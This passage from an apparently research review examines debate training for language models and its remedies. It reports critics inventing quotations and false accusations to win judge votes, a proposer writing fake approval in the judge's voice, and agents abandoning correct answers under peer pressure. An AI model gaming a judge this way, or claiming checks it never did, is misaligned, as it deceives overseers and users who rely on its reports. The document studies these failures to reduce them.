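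Several results fit this account. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, the gains were larger when models debated than when they worked alone. In one run by Reedi and colleagues, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters used many more verified quotations after training, but in one published debate, the text a trained debater wrote outside its quotation tags still included false statements about the story.

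Under both accounts, the model should fabricate fewer references during debates, so measuring fabrication there can't distinguish between them. Researchers should instead measure how often the model looks up a reference before citing it when nothing in the prompt suggests a debate. They could give a model a search tool, train it through adversarial debates on medical questions, and then make ordinary requests for short literature reviews on legal questions. They could check the search logs to see which references it had looked up, and audit the references to see whether they existed and supported the claims.

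The model should also answer the same legal questions with the debate prompt restored. This would separate the effect of changing the subject from the effect of removing the debate. Training a second model with the same judge and search tool but no critic would show whether the critic had contributed anything.

Suppose the model looked up 20% of its references before training and looks up 80% when it debates legal questions afterwards. If it also looks up about 75% when it answers ordinary legal requests, the checking has carried over beyond debate. If it looks up only 25%, it has mostly learned to check references when a critic is likely to challenge them.

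Developers could make the second outcome less likely by leaving the critic and judge out of the proposer's prompt during training, so that a training question looks the same as a user's request. They could also train on many kinds of requests, because a policy trained only on medical questions might still limit its checking to that subject.

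## What trained debaters do wrong, and the remedies tried

What a model carries over from debate training depends on what it learned there, which is hard to tell from accuracy scores. The evidence comes from transcripts, which researchers have read fairly informally. Kenton and colleagues describe their analysis as partly automated and publish five example transcripts, only three of which include a critic. Wells and colleagues, who ran the similar experiment with Qwen debaters, read transcripts by hand and published debates on 20 questions from six stages of training that they chose themselves. Most of what follows therefore describes what debaters did without measuring how often they did it.

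### Critics that invent quotations

In Kenton and colleagues' runs with the weakened judge, which had to rule in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first, the critic came to rely mainly on bluffs. It routinely made up quotations or falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem, using bold type and capitals for emphasis, and the judge was easily swayed. Its valid criticisms were almost all about copying mistakes. The researchers give no rate for invented quotations, and none of the three critiques they published contains one.

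An invented quotation is a citation error, so debate training can produce the kind of error it is meant to reduce. The only sources in these debates were a problem and a solution. Both were in the critic's prompt, so the critic could have copied the words exactly, and poor recall cannot explain the error.

The critic's incentives can explain its false accusations. A persuasive accusation wins the critic votes whether or not it is true, while confirming a right solution earns almost nothing. With the normal judge, about three quarters of the proposer's answers were right at the peak of training, and in those debates the critic could win only by misleading the judge. As the proposer improves, the critic has fewer real errors to find and gets more practice at making false accusations.

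### Winning without finding an error

Critics also learned less blatant tactics. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which had no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. They attribute this to the judge's preference for long text.

The critic that Wells and colleagues trained relied on harsh complaints that solutions were incomplete or fell short of a proof, although the problems had final answers that could be right without a proof. A critic can make these complaints about almost any solution, and no calculation can refute them.

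In their longer debates, the critic spoke both before and after the proposer's rebuttal. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its closing statement. The proposer therefore had nothing to rebut on its turn and no chance to answer the later accusation. A judge cannot tell whether such an accusation went unanswered because it was true or because the debate had ended. Wells and colleagues blame the format, which lets the critic speak last, and a reward that gives it no incentive to be honest.

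Kenton and colleagues' critic was milder with a normal judge and a word limit. It often pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes, though rarely a majority. Every vote adds to the reward, so even one or two can earn the critic more than conceding would. Rewarding only a majority verdict would remove that advantage but make the reward less precise.

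True and false accusations can look alike. In two of the published critiques, the critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt. In one, the critic correctly objects that the proposer's minimum depends on a value that the variables cannot reach. In the other, the proposer correctly finds two values that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence, but the critic wrongly claims that the proposer contradicted itself over a special case. The judge rejected this second accusation only after working through the algebra.

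### What the critic suppressed

Without a critic, the proposer learned different tricks. It used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts, declared problems flawed, and inserted commentary in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. Kenton and colleagues found this impersonation in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all answers by the time it was 60% complete.

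In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question asks how many typing orders are possible after lunch if letter 8 has already been typed. The proposer answered 128, wrongly assuming that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive later. The proposer also included imagined approval from the critic and the judge in its answer. The real judge accepted the answer, even though the judge's own explanation put letter 9 last instead of first.

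During this training the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so the proposer's answers must have caused this.

With the critic present, the proposer's late answers did not show the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Impersonating a judge is relevant to hallucination because the proposer is claiming a check that never took place, as a literature review would if it falsely said that a reviewer had confirmed every reference.

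### Remedies for a dishonest critic

Researchers have tested some remedies and only suggested others.

| Fault | Remedy | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning by length | Limits of 50 to 150 words | Yes |
| Invented quotations and errors | A judge that can reason at length | Yes |
| Invented quotations and errors | A rebuttal from the proposer | Yes |
| Invented quotations | A program that checks quotations | Only in reading debates, with no comparison |
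| Attacks on correct answers | Allowing a draw | In preliminary runs |
| Attacks on correct answers | A penalty for spurious critiques | No |
| Attacks saved for the last turn | Simultaneous final statements | No |

Word limits are the remedy with the best evidence. They stopped the critic from dominating, although at 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes still dominated. Kenton and colleagues found similar peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and the proposer's accuracy remained stable even at 150. They warn that a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error, but they did not measure this effect.

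The word limit could cause more problems when the critic is challenging citations. A critic needs far fewer than 50 words to report that a reference does not exist, but it may have to reproduce the surrounding passage to show that a genuine quotation is misleading. Developers could exempt verified quotations from the limit, but the critic might then pad its case with irrelevant ones.

Giving the judge room to reason also helped. The critic facing the normal judge did not rely on invented quotations as the critic facing a judge limited to 50 words did. Reasoning can also correct the judge's own hallucinations. In an example without debate, the proposer answered 1,024 to a problem about roots, and the judge claimed to recall that this was the known answer. It then recalculated, found that two roots that should have differed both rounded down to 2, and rejected the solution. With a 50-word limit,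 it would have had little chance of doing this. However, when Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, spurious critiques still appeared, but more slowly.

According to Kenton and colleagues, the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the proposer could reply to the critic. But the critic kept bluffing, and the proposer's rebuttals also used capitals, bold type and accusations. In the published example, the critic told the judge to examine a derivative closely without naming any mistake. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge agreed. The derivative was correct, but a proposer that had made a mistake could have written much the same reply.

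Allowing draws could let the critic avoid attacking a sound answer without losing outright. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs, debates with draws did no better than training without a critic and may have done worse, but they do not describe the rules or give figures.

Wells and colleagues suggest a large penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Suppose a false accusation wins an average share *g* of the votes, the proposer exposes it with probability *s*, and exposure costs the critic *L*. If conceding earns nothing, bluffing pays whenever

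*g* > *sL*.

If a critic's bluffs win a quarter of the votes and the proposer exposes half of the bluffs, a penalty above 0.5 deters them. If the proposer exposes only one in twenty, the penalty must exceed 5. A program could expose almost every invented quotation, but a complaint that a solution lacks rigour is much harder to disprove. If the judge decides what counts as spurious, the proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, and the risk of a wrongful penalty may discourage honest critiques.

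The same group also suggested simultaneous final statements, which would stop the critic from reading the proposer's closing statement before writing its own. The critic could still save its attack for the end, when the proposer could not answer it. Banning new accusations in closing statements would address this more directly, if the judge or a program could enforce the ban. Having the last word does not ruin a debate by itself, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, which stayed stable under the word limit.

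A program could easily check quotations in the mathematics debates, because it would only have to search the problem and the solution. The earlier reading experiments used such a program throughout, so they do not show what the debaters would have done without it. In the mathematics debates, the program would catch invented quotations but not a false claim that the proposer had misread the problem, so the critic might switch to accusations that the program cannot check. Wells and colleagues worry about this pattern more generally, and do not know whether successive patches will lead to a robust set of rules or whether new tactics will keep appearing.

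### Agents that agree on a wrong answer

In deliberative debate, by contrast, agents are not rewarded for attacking each other, and they often abandon correct answers to agree with their peers.

Wynn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They put the models into ten different groups of three, let each group discuss a question for two rounds, and compared majority votes before and after. They ran this on three sets of questions, using 100 questions at a time and five random seeds. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set, including all ten on common-sense questions, though some drops were within the margin of error.

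The largest drop was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy of a group of two Llama models and one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, even though the stronger models were in the majority. Discussion helped some groups, mostly on school mathematics.

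Agents were most likely to give up a correct answer when no peer agreed with them. Wynn and colleagues tried telling the agents that they would score points only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers they gave up, and in many cases the number rose. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may hold their positions better.

In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) examined how a peer's past behaviour affects its influence on a model. They first recorded the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions, then showed it a simulated quiz with scripted peers. How often the peers had agreed with the model in earlier rounds varied from never to always. In the current round, each peer either supported the model's answer or gave a different one.

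When peers proposed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its correct answers if those peers had never agreed with it before, but only 54.0% if they always had. When the wrong answer was implausible, the figures were 73.6% and 51.2%. Past agreement can be reasonable evidence of reliability, and it also made the model somewhat more willing to accept a correction when the peers were right. But two models with the same false beliefs will also agree often, and may come to trust each other for that reason.

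Discussion lowers accuracy when it destroys more correct answers than it creates. If *p* is the share of answers that are right at the start, *R* is the share of those that the model keeps, and *U* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects, Song and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

(1 − *p*)*U* − *p*(1 − *R*).

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, then changes a quarter of its right answers to wrong ones and a quarter of its wrong answers to right ones. It loses 15 right answers and gains 10, so its accuracy falls by five points even though the two rates are equal. The more accurate a model is at the start, the more selective it has to be about changing its answers to avoid losing accuracy.

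Training can improve accuracy under peer pressure. Song and colleagues used GRPO to reward correct answers given in the presence of peers. Averaged across models, the most successful version was 65.6% accurate alone and 60.7% accurate with peers, so peer pressure still lowered accuracy by almost five points. According to the paper's abstract, training made models more vulnerable to this pressure than they were originally, but according to its results, their vulnerability was comparable. The method also needs known correct answers, which are often missing for factual writing.

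Methods without an answer key may reward agreement instead, as the consensus training by Srivastava and colleagues does. None of the conformity experiments trained models this way, but a simple calculation shows the danger. Suppose three copies of a model each have a 60% chance of giving the false account of homocysteine and a 40% chance of giving the true one. The majority will be false with probability

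0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

A policy rewarded for matching the majority therefore gets more reward, on average, by giving the false account. If training raises the chance of the false account to 70% and the trained copies produce the next set of labels, the majority label will be false 78.4% of the time, and each round strengthens the error. Conformity makes this harder to notice, because a lone agent with the true account may switch to the false one, and the false label then appears unanimous.

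If the copies had started with a 60% chance of giving the true account, the same process would have made them more likely to give it. It should also discourage random inventions, since independent copies rarely invent the same reference. Rewarding agreement is therefore most dangerous on questions where misconceptions are common.

### Whether the critic's honesty matters

One reply to the finding about invented quotations is that, in adversarial debate, a dishonest critic is acceptable as long as the proposer's first answer improves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton take this position, and Wells and colleagues consider a similar argument.

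The transcripts partly support it. With the weakened judge, the same model invented quotations as the critic but, as the proposer, wrote solutions without the unopposed model's usual tricks. Its behaviour also differed between turns in the same role. When the proposer could reply, its opening solutions improved but its rebuttals became more aggressive. A model can therefore learn a dishonest tactic for one part of a debate without using it in every other part.

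However, Kenton and colleagues did not directly test whether the critic's habits spread. They report that the proposer did not show the tricks seen without a critic, but solutions to competition problems seldom need quotations, so the proposer had little opportunity to invent one. They cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which observed that reward hacking can lead to broader misaligned behaviour.

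A more basic difficulty is that when the proposer and critic share weights, developers cannot release the proposer without the critic. The prompt determines which role the model plays, and many ordinary requests resemble the critic's prompt, such as requests to find mistakes in a report, review a manuscript, or check whether references support the claims that cite them. A model that has learned to find fault with everything might invent a passage in the manuscript and then criticise it. The user would then have to judge the criticism, often with less time to check it than the judge in a debate has.

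Developers could avoid this by training the critic as a separate model and discarding it afterwards, though that takes extra memory. They could also follow debate training with a reward for reviewing accurately. Kenton and colleagues used a similar reward to train their critic to classify solutions, but did not test whether it would undo habits learned in debate.

Researchers could use a simple test to see whether the critic's habits carry over to ordinary requests. They could ask a model to review the same documents before and after debate training, without mentioning debate. Some documents would contain planted errors and others would be sound. A program could count the quotations in each review that do not appear in the document, and the researchers could count the sound passages the model criticised. If either count rose after training, the habits would have carried over.
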